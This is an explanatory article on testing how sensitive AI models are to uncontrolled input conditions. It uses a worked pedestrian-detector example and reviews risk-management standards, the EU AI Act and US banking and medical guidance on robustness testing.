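# Testing how sensitive an AI model is to input conditions nobody controls

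## What uncontrolled variation is and how robustness relates to sensitivity analysis

A robustness test of an AI model measures how well the model keeps performing when the conditions around it change. The people who build and run the system cannot control many of those conditions, such as the weather in front of a camera, wear in a sensor, a gap in a patient's record, or the words a user types. Sensitivity analysis traces changes in the model's output back to the conditions that caused them. Engineers usually need both, because a robustness test that finds a drop in performance doesn't show them what to fix, and a list of influential conditions is little help until someone decides how large a drop the application can tolerate.

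### Controlled and uncontrolled factors

Consider a neural network that finds pedestrians in the images from a car's front camera. A short formula keeps apart the things that affect its output:

*y* = *f*(*x*, *c*, *u*)

Here *y* is the output, a set of boxes around detected people, and *x* is the scene, meaning how many people there are and where they stand. The controlled factors *c* are those the developer or operator sets, such as the training images, the resolution, and the confidence score below which the software discards a box. The uncontrolled factors *u* affect the image or its surroundings during use, but neither the developer nor the operator sets them. They include fog, low sun, mud on the lens, vibration and the slow ageing of the sensor.

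The output should change when *x* changes, but change little or not at all when only *u* does. This is difficult because the network receives both in a single array of pixels, and nothing marks which part of the brightness comes from a coat and which from the fog in front of it.

Whether a condition belongs to *c* or *u* depends on whose control is being considered. A chatbot's developer cannot control how users word their prompts, though the users themselves fully can. Minitab's *Factors in Taguchi designs*, a page of software documentation, gives the example of a cake-mix maker who chooses the ingredients but cannot control the temperature and humidity of the customer's kitchen.

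Whether a factor counts as uncontrolled also depends on cost. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Concept of Noise in Robust Design* counts a factor as noise if it is impossible, difficult or expensive to control. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, every variable is controllable at some price, so engineers should observe its effect before deciding whether to treat it as controlled or as noise. Mud on the lens, for example, is uncontrolled until the manufacturer fits a washer. Whether the washer is worth fitting depends on how much harm the mud does, which a sensitivity analysis can measure.

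### Taguchi's noise factors

The distinction comes from quality engineering, particularly the work of the Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi, who called uncontrolled factors "noise factors". The standard example, retold in Minitab's *Create Taguchi Design*, is the Ina Tile Company in the 1950s. Too many of its tiles came out the wrong size because the temperature in the kiln varied. A new kiln would have cost too much, so temperature was a noise factor. Its engineers found by experiment that putting more lime in the clay made the tiles less sensitive to temperature, and they did not change the kiln.

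That experiment was possible because an experimenter can set noise factors in a trial even though nobody sets them in use. All later testing relies on this property. *Observation-Driven Configuration of Complex Software Systems* (2010) applies the idea to software, where the operator of a system cannot choose the load on the network but a tester can simulate light and heavy loads and record what happens. Miller and Mak (2024) point out in *Targeted Variance Reduction* that a computer experiment can even fix quantities that nobody can control outdoors, such as air humidity, and can draw their values from historical weather records. Tests of AI models usually use a perturbation, a deliberate change to a test input that imitates an uncontrolled factor. For example, a tester adds synthetic fog to a clear photograph or typing errors to a clean question. The quality of the result depends on how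 well the perturbation imitates the real factor.

Noise in this tradition includes much more than static on a signal. The MIT lecture divides it into external noise (weather, vibration, human error), unit-to-unit noise (manufacturing differences between cameras) and deterioration. All three affect the pedestrian detector's input, but a test set recorded with one new camera on dry days would contain almost none of this variation.

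Controlled and uncontrolled factors can also interact, which means that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Georgia Tech's *Robust Parameter Design*, a set of lecture slides, gives a simple model of this. In the notation used above, and leaving *x* fixed, it reads

*y* = *μ* + *αc* + (*β* + *γc*)*u* + *ε*

where *ε* is random error and the Greek letters before it are constants. The output changes by *β* + *γc* for each unit of *u*, so the effect of the uncontrolled factor depends on the setting of the controlled one. Ina Tile exploited exactly this, with lime as *c* and temperature as *u*. For a tester the formula carries a warning: a measured sensitivity to fog belongs to the confidence threshold and the training data in force on the day of the test, and it may not survive a change in either.

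The international standard ISO 16336, *Applications of statistical and related methods to new technology and product development* (2014), uses Taguchi's vocabulary. It defines "robust" as "minimized variability of product's function under various noise conditions". The standard covers software as well as machines and chemicals, and ISO confirmed it in December 2025. It pairs noise with "signal", the input that a user changes on purpose to obtain a response. A robust product must respond to signal as well as resist noise, because a detector that never reports a pedestrian is unaffected by fog but also fails to respond to pedestrians.

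### How much the output varies, what causes it, and whether it is acceptable

People use "uncertainty analysis", "sensitivity analysis" and "robustness" loosely, sometimes as synonyms. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) distinguish the first two. Uncertainty analysis measures how much the output varies in total when the inputs range over their plausible values, and sensitivity analysis divides that variation among the inputs. Robustness adds the requirement that the system maintain its level of performance when conditions vary.

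The answers can differ widely. Suppose engineers measure the share of pedestrians that the detector finds, with and without fog, and with a clean and a dirty lens.

| | No fog | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Clean lens | 95% | 90% |
| Dirty lens | 93% | 70% |

Suppose also that the four conditions are equally common. The uncertainty analysis is then quick: the detection rate averages 87%, ranges from 70% to 95%, and has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. None of this identifies a cause. For the sensitivity analysis, the engineers compare averages. The rate is 94% without fog and 80% with it, and this difference accounts for 49% of the variance. Dirt accounts for 30% by the same method. The remaining 20% or so comes from the interaction, because fog and dirt together do far more damage than their separate effects would suggest. (Statisticians call such shares of variance Sobol' indices.)

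Whether the detector is robust depends on the requirement. It passes if the requirement is an average of at least 85%, but if it must reach 85% in every listed condition, it fails badly in one of the four. The two analyses can't settle which requirement applies, because that depends on how the system is used, not on its data. The amount of variation alone doesn't determine robustness, since a model's performance can vary a lot and stay acceptable, or barely vary and stay below the requirement.

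Saltelli and colleagues put uncertainty analysis before sensitivity analysis because one has to estimate the variation before one can divide it among its sources. In practice, the two terms are not always kept separate. *Good practice in sensitivity analysis for metrology* (Venton and Wright, 2024) cites a review of 280 papers with "sensitivity analysis" in the title, abstract or keywords; 24 of them contained only an uncertainty analysis. Economists commonly mix the terms, and often use "sensitivity analysis" to mean a check that a conclusion holds under different modelling choices.

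*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) applies sensitivity analysis in the strict sense to language models. It reports an analysis of variance over four factors: the wording of the prompt, its template, the number of worked examples in it, and the temperature (a setting for how random the output is). About 70% of the statistical tests showed no significant effect. On some datasets, the wording and the number of examples had a detectable effect, but its size stayed below 0.005. Only the wording is clearly outside a developer's control, so the study mixes *c* and *u*. It also measures performance over whole datasets, which can stay level while some individual answers become correct and others become incorrect.

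Robustness has competing definitions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft standard, describes it as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) defines it only with regard to specified circumstances. In one of its examples, a system that predicts the motion of other vehicles should tolerate slight changes in lidar intensity caused by fog and small errors in the position of a box. Testers can use only the narrower definition, because no finite test covers every circumstance. In practice the ISO/IEC draft comes close to this definition, because it requires an organisation to document the domain of use (the range of inputs and conditions for which the system is intended) and the atypical conditions under assessment.

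In the ISO/IEC draft, stability means that the output stays the same under a specified perturbation. A detector that misses the same cyclist in sunshine and in rain is stable on that image, even though it is wrong both times. Sensitivity here means how much the output changes when a factor changes. In medicine, it means the share of true cases that a test finds, which for the pedestrian detector would be the percentages in the table.

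### Local and global analysis

A sensitivity analysis can be local or global. The simplest local analysis takes the derivative ∂*y*/∂*u*ᵢ at one chosen point, which is the rate at which the output *y* changes with the factor *u*ᵢ. A global analysis varies all the factors over their whole ranges and measures how much each one contributes to the result.

For a linear model, the derivative at one point is enough to work out the effect over the whole range, because the slope is the same everywhere. Venton and Wright plot a nonlinear function whose slope changes in size and even in sign across its range, so the derivative at one point does not show the effect over the whole range. Derivatives with different units, such as a change per millimetre of rain and a change per degree of temperature, are also not directly comparable, and a large derivative matters little if the factor barely varies in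 use.

The pedestrian detector has the same problem. An engineer who starts from a clean lens in clear weather and changes one thing at a time will find that fog reduces performance by 5 points and dirt reduces it by 2. Adding these gives an expected loss of 7 points for a dirty lens in fog, but the true loss is 25. Local analysis is still useful, as Venton and Wright note, when a model operates around one point. A camera bolted above an indoor conveyor belt, under constant light, may be such a case, but a camera on a car is not.

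Machine-learning researchers use "local" and "global" differently, which causes confusion. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) defines local robustness for a single input, such as one photograph, as the share of random perturbations within a small radius that leave the output unchanged. Averaging that share over photographs from the whole input distribution gives a global figure. This figure covers a wide range of *x* but only small perturbations of each input, whereas global sensitivity analysis in Saltelli's sense covers a wide range of *u*. A detector could do very well on the averaged measure and still fail in heavy fog, which changes an image by far more than a small radius allows.

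### Variation without intent and inputs chosen by an opponent

Much of the research on robustness in deep learning deals with adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model fail. An attacker looks for an input that works and then uses it every time. Fog, by contrast, occurs without anyone choosing it to make the model fail, and its frequency can be estimated from weather records.

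Suppose fog and a dirty lens each occur on 10% of drives, independently. The detector then finds about 94% of pedestrians on average, because the two occur together on only one drive in a hundred. Someone who could choose the conditions would always choose that combination, so the relevant figure would be 70%.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, state the contrast formally for a classifier, a model that assigns a label to each input. Fix an input and a limit on the size of the perturbation. Adversarial robustness equals 1 if the label is correct under every perturbation within the limit, and 0 if even one perturbation produces an error. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the label is correct when the perturbation comes at random from a stated distribution. If one perturbation in a million causes an error and all are equally likely,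 the adversarial score is 0 and the probabilistic score is 0.999999. (Zhao's version counts unchanged labels instead of correct ones, so an image that the model always gets wrong in the same way scores 1 there and 0 here.)

Zhao assigns the adversarial measure to security and the probabilistic one to safety and reliability, where it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable threshold. That seems right for uncontrolled variation, but the probabilistic measure depends heavily on the stated distribution. Wang and colleagues object that testers rarely know this distribution, and that the usual Gaussian or uniform noise is only illustrative. Camera noise may grow in the darker parts of an image, and motion blur depends on how fast the object is moving. They propose taking the lowest probabilistic score over a set of plausible distributions. This figure cannot exceed the score under any distribution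 in the set or fall below the adversarial score. If the set includes every possible distribution, it equals the adversarial score, because one of those distributions puts all its weight on the single worst perturbation. A tester who knows nothing about how often different conditions occur is therefore left with the adversarial score, so any real knowledge of these frequencies, such as how often fog occurs, is useful.

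A high adversarial score guarantees a probabilistic score at least as high, provided the random perturbations stay within the same size limit. But a model with a high probabilistic score can still have an adversarial score of 0, so a good result under natural noise does not establish safety from attack. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 image classifiers across seven datasets. It found that training on adversarial examples generally improved both scores, with some loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Methods aimed at random perturbations kept more of that accuracy but provided less adversarial robustness.

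Uncontrolled variation can include malicious inputs, as long as they arrive with a frequency that someone can estimate and don't come from a search for failures. Wang and colleagues group an unsophisticated attacker who only sends random noise with the random sources, and the MIT lecture lists misuse and abuse as external noises, along with humidity.

Some standards nevertheless use "robustness" for both. The ISO/IEC draft states that robustness within the intended domain includes adversarial robustness, and its examples of how to measure a drop in performance include both Gaussian noise and inputs designed to deceive the network. A supplier could truthfully report a robustness figure based on either kind of input, so a buyer has to ask how the supplier chose the test inputs.

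## Where the test belongs in a risk management process

A buyer who knows how a supplier chose the test inputs still has to decide whether the result is good enough. Organisations make such decisions through risk management. The international guidance for AI, ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), adapts a general risk standard, ISO 31000. It centres on a cycle in which an organisation identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how harmful each risk is, evaluates the risks against criteria, treats the ones that are too large and monitors the outcome. The robustness test belongs mainly to the analysis step, but it depends on the risks already identified and provides evidence for all the later steps.

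### What the test takes in and hands on

Identification gives the tester a list of conditions. ISO's draft standard on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029-3, describes two ways to build it. Engineers can work from the top down, dividing the domain of use into parts such as weather, lighting and road conditions and deriving perturbations from each. They can also work from the bottom up, starting with failures recorded in the field, which may reveal a kind of perturbation nobody had thought of. The test only covers conditions on the list, so if the makers of the pedestrian detector leave out mud, the test will not reveal the omission.

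In the analysis, the organisation estimates each risk. For CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies, a risk consists of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. A robustness test contributes to the probability, and only to one part of it:

P(harm) = Σₖ *p*ₖ *m*ₖ *h*ₖ

For each condition *k*, *p*ₖ is how often it occurs, *m*ₖ is the share of pedestrians the detector misses in it, and *h*ₖ is the probability that a miss ends in an injury. The test measures *m*ₖ. *p*ₖ has to come from weather records and surveys of dirty lenses, and *h*ₖ depends on the rest of the car and on the driver.

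Suppose again that fog and a dirty lens each occur on 10% of drives, independently of each other, and that pedestrians are equally common on all drives. At the detection rates given earlier, 10,000 pedestrians divide as follows.

| Condition | Pedestrians | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean lens, no fog | 8,100 | 405 |
| Clean lens, fog | 900 | 90 |
| Dirty lens, no fog | 900 | 63 |
| Dirty lens, fog | 100 | 30 |

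The detector misses 588 people, more than two thirds of them in the easiest condition, because that condition is so common. Fog still matters because a driver also sees less in it and is less likely to correct the detector's mistake, so *h*ₖ is probably higher there.

In the evaluation, the organisation compares these results with a criterion it has already chosen. As before, the detector passes if the 85% limit applies to the average, but fails if it applies to every condition.

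To choose a treatment, the organisation needs to know what caused the failure, and the sensitivity analysis provides this. A washer that always kept the lens clean would reduce the misses by only 6%, from 588 to 550, but it would raise the lowest detection rate from 70% to 90%. A manufacturer therefore has little reason to fit the washer if it has to meet the criterion on average, but a very good reason if it has to meet it in every condition. Fitting the washer changes a controlled factor, so the engineers must then run the test again.

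The manufacturer could instead have the car hand control to the driver when the lens is dirty in fog. ISO's draft allows for organisational measures of this kind. The detection rate in those conditions then matters less, but the tester must find out how reliably the system recognises them.

The test supplies monitoring with thresholds and the assumptions behind them. If fog turns out to occur on 20% of drives instead of the assumed share, the estimated risk is wrong even though every measurement of *m*ₖ was right. Failures in the field also add new conditions to the list at the start of the cycle.

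CEN-CENELEC's draft puts testing in its own clause, between risk evaluation and risk control, and requires a written test plan in the provider's risk management file. Unlike ISO 31000, which defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, the draft covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights and excludes risks to the organisation itself. The same 30 missed pedestrians could appear as the cost of a recall in a file that follows ISO 31000 and as injuries in one that follows the draft.

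The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the work differently. Its voluntary framework, *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping corresponds roughly to identification, measuring to analysis, and managing to treatment, while governing covers responsibilities across the whole organisation. The functions need not happen in that order, according to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023).

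The robustness test falls under "measure". NIST's *Measure*, part of a companion playbook, advises organisations to start with the most significant risks and to document any that they will not or cannot measure. An organisation should therefore document any factor that is too expensive to test. Under two of the framework's more detailed items, which myctrl.tools reproduces, the organisation should also demonstrate performance in conditions similar to those of deployment and document how far the results generalise beyond the conditions in which it developed the technology.

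NIST is revising the framework but has not yet published a new version. In July 2025, the White House asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those removals would not affect robustness testing, but the revision may include other changes.

### Duties over the life of the system

The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 sets out work on robustness at seven stages in the life of a neural network, so a single test before release is not enough to follow it.

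| Stage | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| Inception | Specifies the robustness objectives, metrics and perturbations, and normally the thresholds |
| Design and development | Describes the data, including its expected ranges, gaps and noise; plans the assessment; sets thresholds for any new risks |
| Verification and validation | Measures performance across the domain of use and compares each part with its threshold |
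| Deployment | Checks whether new hardware, software or numerical precision has affected robustness |
| Operation and monitoring | Regularly collects data from actual use and applies the same thresholds to it |
| Re-evaluation | Repeats the earlier assessments and records how the network and its domain have changed |
| Retirement | Makes a final assessment, which can inform the design of a replacement |

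Most of these are requirements, but the checks at deployment and retirement are only recommendations. The deployment check is easy to overlook. A company may validate a detector on a large computer and then reduce its numerical precision to fit it on the chip in a car, so the network in the car differs slightly from the one that passed.

During verification and validation, the organisation must test each perturbation separately where possible, as well as meaningful combinations. With a limit of 85%, the pedestrian detector would pass separate tests for fog and for dirt, and fail only the combined one. The draft leaves the organisation to decide which combinations are meaningful, and twenty factors already give 190 pairs.

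An organisation that sets no threshold at inception must set one during design and development, after considering the system's baseline performance. This is sensible when nobody yet knows what performance is achievable. It also lets a team choose a limit that its model is likely to meet.

Once a system is in use, higher-risk applications need more frequent assessment. If a network continues to learn after release, the organisation must test each updated version on both the old and the new data. Otherwise a detector that adapts to a snowy winter could get worse at recognising people in summer without anyone noticing.

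The draft may still change. By June 2026, ISO's project page showed that member voting had closed but the document was still under development. The draft covers only statistical methods for neural networks. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof.

### Six steps for a single assessment

The life-cycle stages determine when to assess robustness. For the assessment itself, AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, recommends six steps in its guide to robustness:

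1. Set the robustness objectives and choose metrics for them.
2. Plan experiments, using statistical, formal or empirical methods or some combination.
3. Run the experiments and record the datasets, outputs and results.
4. Analyse the results against the metrics from step 1.
5. Interpret them, looking at the experiments together and at how the results change over time.
6. Decide whether the system is robust enough, and if it isn't, return to the step where the deficiency can be corrected.

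One of the guide's examples is a system that detects false reports. In the risk analysis, the provider finds that a few particular words might cause the system to label a true report as false, so that nobody deals with it properly. The provider therefore selects equal numbers of true and false reports, changes 5% of the words in each at random, and checks how the output changes. This test follows directly from the identified risk, but random changes only crudely imitate the way people's descriptions of the same event differ. People choose different synonyms, leave things out and make spelling mistakes. A system could handle the random changes well and still be sensitive to an informal style.

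In another example, a system that ranks employees for promotion draws on several sources, any of which may fail to supply a record. An employee with an incomplete file could then receive an unfairly low score. To reduce the amount of missing data, which is the uncontrolled factor here, the provider has the system alert staff to employees whose files contain less information than average. The system also produces a second ranking that estimates the missing values from employees with complete files, so that the gaps have less effect on the output.

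In the sixth step, AESIA tells providers to repeat the process until they reach the robustness goal. Its suggested corrections include adding metrics, redesigning the experiments and changing how the data are collected. These changes may be legitimate if the original test was poor. But a team that keeps revising the test until the model passes has learned little about the model, so it needs to record each revision and the reason for it.

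AESIA also divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider has to give the deployer a way to observe and report a loss of robustness, and the deployer needs enough training to recognise one. This division is reasonable because the deployer sees the conditions in which the system operates, such as fog.

### What the EU AI Act requires and when

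AESIA wrote its non-binding guide to help companies prepare for the EU's AI Act. The Act places its main testing duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. Some systems count as high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment or promotion at work. Others count as high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already regulates.

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the life of the AI system. The provider must identify and analyse foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and use data collected after release to look for new ones. It must also test the AI system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance and suited to the system's intended purpose. A robustness test with a limit set beforehand fits this description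 well.

Article 15, which AESIA reproduces in full, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the life cycle. Its fourth paragraph, the closest to the subject of uncontrolled factors, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Providers can achieve robustness through redundancy, such as a backup system. The fifth paragraph covers attacks, so the Act separates the two kinds of input that the ISO/IEC draft combines under "robustness".

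The wording leaves it somewhat unclear how much robustness is enough. "Appropriate" suggests a level that depends on the use, and "as resilient as possible" that a provider should keep improving as long as it can. Neither article mentions sensitivity analysis, but Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness that users can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. To list those circumstances, a provider would probably need some analysis of which factors matter.

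These rules do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act and postponed them, partly because the supporting standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the requirement it covers. The European Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. The standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

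The robustness standard is among the unfinished ones. In December 2025, AESIA's guide still referred readers to prEN 18229-2, a planned standard covering both accuracy and robustness. Robustness has since become a separate project. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, lists it as Part 5, with a starting date of 4 August 2026. The first high-risk rules apply sixteen months later. Given the earlier delays, providers should probably plan to justify their own methods.

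### Bank supervisors and medical regulators in the United States

In April 2011, long before the AI Act, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve calls SR 11-7. It advised banks to use sensitivity analysis, where appropriate, to check that small changes in a model's inputs and parameters changed its output by the expected amount. It also recommended varying several inputs at once to look for unexpected interactions.

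The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, appeared on 17 April 2026. It does not contain the terms "sensitivity analysis" or "robustness". Its examples of testing are trying the model on data from outside the training sample or from a later period, comparing different assumptions and methods, and critically assessing the quality and relevance of the data. For validation, it adds comparing a model's output with actual outcomes, and for monitoring it mentions changes in clients, products and market conditions.

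Banks can still choose sensitivity analysis, because SR 26-2 lets them use methods that suit the complexity and importance of the model. But a validator who wants to require it can no longer cite a sentence in the current guidance. Comparing a model's output with later events is a poor substitute in one respect, because it covers only conditions that have already occurred. A credit model tested this way during five calm years has not been tested against a recession.

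SR 26-2 doesn't set enforceable standards, but supervisors can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. It covers AI models other than generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced a future request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

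In November 2026, the OCC (2026) partly filled this gap with a framework for its examiners, aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. Following an executive order, the framework uses "super intelligence" for what the government previously called artificial intelligence, so the term is not limited to systems that surpass people. The framework ties the strength of a bank's controls to the consequences of failure, so a simple rule-based program that can initiate payments may need more control than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

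*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that banks may adjust their thresholds to a system's expected variability as well as its consequences, and may monitor rare events that could cause serious harm alongside average performance. The framework creates no new requirements.

Medical regulators put more emphasis on the setting of the test. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that testing should demonstrate performance in clinically relevant conditions. Developers should consider the intended patients, the clinical environment, the measurements the device receives and possible confounding factors. Several of these are uncontrolled factors, though the principles do not use that term.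 For example, a hospital's scanner may differ from the one that produced the training images, and the developer cannot choose which scanner the hospital buys.

### Thresholds without numbers

None of these documents contains a general pass mark for robustness. CEN-CENELEC's draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but explicitly leaves the acceptable levels open. ISO's draft requires a threshold to be set before the assessment begins, and counts a system as robust if its performance drops by less than that threshold. A manufacturer that chose a threshold of 30 percentage points could therefore call the pedestrian detector robust, since it loses 25 points between the best condition and the worst. The draft requires the choice of threshold to take account of the task, the context and good practice. A 30-point threshold would be hard to defend on those grounds,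 but the people writing the defence would work for the manufacturer, which needs the system to pass.

The usual reply is that acceptable variation depends on the use. A 25-point loss of accuracy might be a minor annoyance in an app that sorts holiday photographs, but no sensible limit for that app would suit a car. The Federal Reserve similarly notes that the same kind of model can carry different risks at different banks, depending on how each bank uses it. A universal limit would also have to cover different measures, and a 5-point loss of accuracy has no obvious equivalent in the error of a temperature forecast.

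This is a good argument against one number for every AI system, but a much weaker one against numbers for a particular use, some of which already exist outside AI standards. AESIA gives the example of an AI-controlled insulin pump, which must keep each dose within the manufacturer's recommended limits. Those limits come from medical knowledge about insulin and apply whether a neural network or a simple timer controls the pump. A standard for pedestrian detection could likewise specify a minimum detection rate in fog of a stated density.

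Where no such figure exists, requiring a threshold in advance still has some value, because a manufacturer that has to write down "30 points" and explain it before the test gives a regulator or buyer something definite to challenge. Anyone told that a system is robust should therefore ask what threshold the supplier set, when and why.

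## Listing the uncontrolled factors and setting their ranges

The choice of factors and their ranges matters as much as the choice of threshold. Even a strict, well-justified threshold for the pedestrian detector means little if the test includes only light fog.

### From the domain of use and from failures

Engineers working from the top down need to describe the domain of use as a set of parameters with permitted values. In aviation, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) take the parameters and their values from the operational requirements, which state the conditions in which a system has to work. If the detector's requirements include night driving, 130 km/h and −20 °C, engineers might list headlight glare, motion blur and ice on the lens as factors.

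Safety engineers use a more systematic method called hazard and operability analysis. They combine each parameter of a system with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to work out what would follow. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied it to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. For the number of light sources, the resulting *CV-HAZOP Checklist* links "no" to an image that contains only the sensor's own noise, "more" to overexposure or missing shadows, and "less" to parts of the scene that are too faint. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that the work took nine experts a year and produced more than 900 entries. Few companies can repeat that work for each product, but the checklist is public, so a team can start by deleting the entries that don't apply to its camera.

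A small team can also follow MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture by interviewing customers, suppliers and service staff, and looking for factors of each type (external, unit-to-unit and deterioration) until it has a dozen or more. The team then ranks the factors, keeps the most important and groups related ones.

The bottom-up approach starts with a failure. Suppose a car's recording shows that the detector missed a cyclist because a wet road reflected the headlights. The engineers add reflections to the list of factors and search other recordings for them. This approach requires that the system, or a similar one, already be in use, and it depends on someone noticing the failure. If the detector misses a pedestrian whom the driver sees in time, the failure may go unreported.

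ISO's draft standard on neural networks recommends the top-down approach at inception, when there are usually no field data, and bottom-up adjustments during development. It also requires the organisation to document whether it is assessing robustness inside or outside the intended domain. In its example, a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany should cope with background voices and cheap microphones, which are inside the domain, but Austrian German is outside it. The developer can test the system on Austrian speakers without committing to support them, so that users know what to expect.

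A change in proportions can also take a system outside its domain. If the developer assumed equal numbers of male and female speakers but 80% of the actual speakers are men, overall performance may change even though no single recording is unusual. The list therefore needs frequencies as well as ranges. Drawing the boundary of the domain can also be difficult, and Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, describes it as a key remaining challenge for developers who follow the European aviation regulator's framework.

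### A factor table for the pedestrian detector

The values below are invented, but a real inventory could have the same form. Fog and dirt keep the frequencies used earlier.

| Factor | Normal value | Realistic range | Frequency | Source of the estimate | Correlated factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Visibility above 10 km | 50 m to 1 km | 10% of drives | Hourly records from weather stations near the routes | Darkness, wet road, dirty lens |
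| Dirt on the lens | None | 1–30% of the lens covered | 10% of drives | Photographs taken at 500 service visits | Rain, road salt, fog |
| Low sun | Sun high or behind the car | 0–15° above the horizon, ahead of the car | 6% of drives | Calculation from time, position and direction of travel | Season, rush-hour traffic |
| Vibration | Blur below 1 pixel | 1–5 pixels | 15% of drives | Accelerometer logs | Speed, road surface, darkness |
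| Ageing of the sensor | Noise level when new | Up to twice that level | All cars, increasing with age | Manufacturer's specification and three engineers' estimates | Heat |

The ranges describe physical conditions, such as fog, rather than pixel values. As AESIA's guide points out, valid ranges are harder to specify when individual input features have no meaning of their own. A pixel can take any value from 0 to 255, but a tester can't work out a range for fog from those limits.

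### Setting a range or distribution

Logs are usually the best source for these ranges, because they show how often each value occurred as well as the extremes. A tester might set the ordinary range from the 1st to the 99th percentile and examine the values beyond it separately. But logs can easily miss rare conditions. If something occurs on one drive in 200, a log of 200 drives has a 37% chance of missing it. A log can also systematically exclude the worst conditions, for example if the camera switches off in extreme cold.

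An instrument's specification often gives limits without a distribution. If a camera's brightness is accurate to within ±2% and nothing more is known, the tester can treat every value between the limits as equally likely, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.2%. If the manufacturer states that 95% of cameras fall within ±2%, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 1% is more suitable. Specifications often describe new equipment, so they may not cover ageing.

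Without logs or specifications, the tester has to ask experts. It helps to ask each one separately for a most likely value, a low value that only one drive in twenty would fall below, and a high value that only one in twenty would exceed. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so the tester should compare their answers with whatever data exist. The source column in the table shows which rows depend on opinion.

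If the range is too narrow, the test can miss a failure. A detector that works down to a visibility of 200 m and fails at 100 m will pass a test that stops at 200 m. A range that is too wide may include fog so thick that no camera could see a pedestrian, which lowers every model's score without helping the engineers choose a model. Extreme conditions can still be informative if the tester reports them separately. For example, *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with three levels of typing errors and treated the highest as a stress test, not as typical typing.

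The width of a range also affects how much of the variation the sensitivity analysis attributes to that factor. Suppose a factor *u* changes the output by *β* per unit and is equally likely to take any value in a range of width *w*. It then contributes a variance of

*β*²*w*²/12

so doubling the width quadruples the contribution. If two independent factors each account for half the variance, doubling the range of one raises its share to 80%, although the model has not changed. An engineer who guesses a generous range for fog and a cautious one for dirt may therefore conclude that fog is the main problem simply because of the guesses.

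Ignoring correlation can be just as misleading. The earlier calculation treated fog and dirt as independent, so they occurred together on 1% of drives and the detector missed 588 of 10,000 pedestrians. Suppose each factor still occurs on 10% of drives, but 40% of foggy drives also involve a dirty lens, perhaps because both are common in winter. Fog and dirt then occur together on 4% of drives, and the detector misses 120 pedestrians in those conditions instead of 30, which raises the total to 642. A washer that kept the lens clean would prevent 14% of the misses instead of 6%. Correlation can also rule out combinations, such as snow at 30 °C, which helps the tester choose what to run.

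### Transformed data, matched pairs and separate sets

Next, the tester needs data in which the listed factors vary. ISO's draft distinguishes three types of dataset, and the choice among them depends mainly on whether the tester can imitate the factor convincingly.

The tester takes an ordinary dataset that represents the domain of use, which the draft calls a "common dataset", and transforms it automatically, for example by adding synthetic fog to 5,000 photographs. This method suits factors that software can imitate well, because it takes little effort and the tester can choose the strength of each effect. Nobody has to label the photographs if the test only compares the outputs before and after the change. However, the imitation may miss some real effects, such as the halos that fog produces around headlights.

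In matched pairs, each normal example has an abnormal counterpart that should differ only in the factor under test. For example, two cameras side by side, one with mud on its lens, could photograph the same street at the same moment. Pairs are useful when the factor is hard to imitate realistically and the tester wants to know which individual outputs change. They are expensive to collect, and sometimes impossible, because nobody can photograph the same crowd at the same moment with and without natural fog. Testers can sometimes find near-matches in existing archives, such as footage from a fixed traffic camera.

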